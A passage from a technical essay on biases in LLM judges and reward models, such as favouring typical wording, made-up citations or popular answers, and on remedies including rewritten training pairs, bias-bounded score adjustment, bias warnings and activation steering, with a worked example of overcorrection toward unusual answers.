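To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten pairs to the training data, always labeling the version with more of the unwanted feature as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

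Typicality is not one of the five features, and jargon usually makes text less typical. The same approach might still work for typicality if the pairs had independently checked answers. The training data would need both correct typical answers and correct unusual ones, because typical answers are often right and always labeling them as worse would be a mistake.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduce JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They start with pairs of answers that people have compared, then add an irrelevant feature, such as a citation, a confident tone or a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. A strong model removes pairs where the change reversed which answer is better. The bias score counts only cases that the judge originally got right, so its existing mistakes aren't counted as effects of the added feature.

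This is a good way to test whether a claimed majority sways a judge, but it leaves out a closer example of typicality. One question asks what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The correct answer is that the person let the awkwardness continue. The wrong answer is that they tried to start a conversation, as if they had used the familiar expression "break the ice". In an earlier benchmark, a preference for such answers counts as a bias, but Zhou and colleagues call it an error of knowledge or reasoning. It could be either, but bias is the better explanation if the judge can interpret the sentence correctly on its own and still prefers the familiar reading.

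They also train judges on pairs in which the rejected answer has one of the unwanted features. They report that this reduces the biases and largely preserves the judges' general ability.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, adjust a judge's scores instead of retraining it. They aim to guarantee that an irrelevant change, such as reformatting an answer, will rarely have much effect. If $M$ is the list of adjusted scores and $M'$ is the list after such a change, the guarantee is

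$$P(\|M - M'\| > \tau) \le \delta$$

where $\|M - M'\|$ is the distance between the two lists. The evaluator chooses the tolerance $\tau$ and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, $\delta$.

The evaluator first makes many such changes and measures the typical distance they cause, $\Delta$. The guarantee requires

$$\tau > \Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.01, $\Delta$ must be below about 0.035. If the measured $\Delta$ is 0.2, the evaluator can meet the requirement by shrinking all the scores towards a central value until their spread is less than 18% of the original. The method then adds random noise, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it, because the formula sets only an upper limit on the amount.

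In tests with four judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This agreement is reassuring if the original rankings were sound. But if a judge scores Philadelphia above Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania, shrinking both scores reduces Philadelphia's lead without correcting the error.

The guarantee covers the stability of a judge's scores, not their correctness, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy it. Feuer and colleagues say that their "ideal" judgment is the one the judge would have given without unwanted bias, and that it need not be correct. The guarantee also applies only to the batch of answers tested, the kinds of changes tested, and other changes with no larger effect. Rewording could be one of the changes tested, so the method could limit a bias towards typical wording. It is less suited to limiting a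 bias towards typical content, because replacing one claim with another usually changes whether the answer is true.

### Warnings and changes inside the model

A warning can help a judge resist a known bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding made-up citations to wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time with ordinary instructions and 90.6% with a warning about the bias. For Gemma 4 26B, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking the judges to criticize their first verdicts and reconsider helped less, raising accuracy to 84.4% for Claude and 65.6% for Gemma.

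Warnings seem to help less when the wrong options are popular. In Abdallah and colleagues' experiments with such options, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by more than four points.

Xu and colleagues changed the judge's internal activity instead. They compared this activity when the model scored an answer with and without an irrelevant cue, and used the difference to find a direction associated with the bias. Shifting the activity in that direction reproduced biased scores on ordinary answers, and shifting it the other way brought biased scores back towards normal. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

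The same internal signals can help detect unreliable scores. Given one case where a cue had lowered the score and one where it hadn't, a simple predictor using these signals identified the lowered score about 82% of the time on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. Applying this predictor to typicality bias would require access to the model's internals and paired examples of typicality, since the seven cues Xu and colleagues studied don't include ordinary wording or content.

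### Rewarding oddness

Overcorrection can make a judge favor unusual answers because they are unusual. Suppose training reverses the bias of the second judge in the first table, so that it accepts 70% of typical truths, 95% of atypical truths, 10% of typical falsehoods and 40% of atypical falsehoods.

| | Leans towards typical answers | Leans towards odd answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only typical falsehoods and atypical truths | 65% | 92.5% |
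| Equal numbers of all four kinds | 79% | 79% |
| Ordinary test set | 90% | 68% |

Testing only misleading questions would make the training look like a great success. Balanced accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is the same for both judges. The evaluator has to look at the four acceptance rates separately to see whether the judge has started to reject typical truths or accept atypical falsehoods.

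Model judges can make this error without any correction. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, had a model search for unknown biases by studying judges' mistakes and their explanations for them. One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. To confirm a suspected bias, the system rewrites wrong answers to exploit it and checks whether the judge makes more mistakes. Any increase counts, however small, so some of the biases on its list could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor jargon more than people do, which is firmer evidence that unusual wording can sometimes help an answer.

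Many tests of corrections can't detect this error. Yin and colleagues always attached the made-up citation to the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Their tests of confident wording and polished formatting have the same weakness. A better test would attach each feature to the right answer half the time.

Abdallah and colleagues include such a check. Their correction reduces a model's preference for popular options by an amount that depends on the question. When the wrong options were more popular than the right one, it raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models. That gain alone is weak evidence, because always choosing the least popular option would score 100% on these questions. When the wrong options were less popular, that strategy would score zero, but the correction still raised accuracy by 2.2 points, so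 it evidently did more than favor obscure answers. However, its strength was fitted to a sample of questions with known answers, so it may work less well on a different mix.

A judge trained only on cases where the majority is wrong may also learn to side with the minority regardless of the evidence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes a judge trained this way and rewarded for choosing minority answers supported by evidence. The judge compares the lines of reasoning at the points where they diverge, instead of counting how many reach each answer. It was up to five percentage points more accurate than a majority vote across five setups. If it had only learned to side with the minority, it would have done much worse than the vote wherever the majority was usually right.
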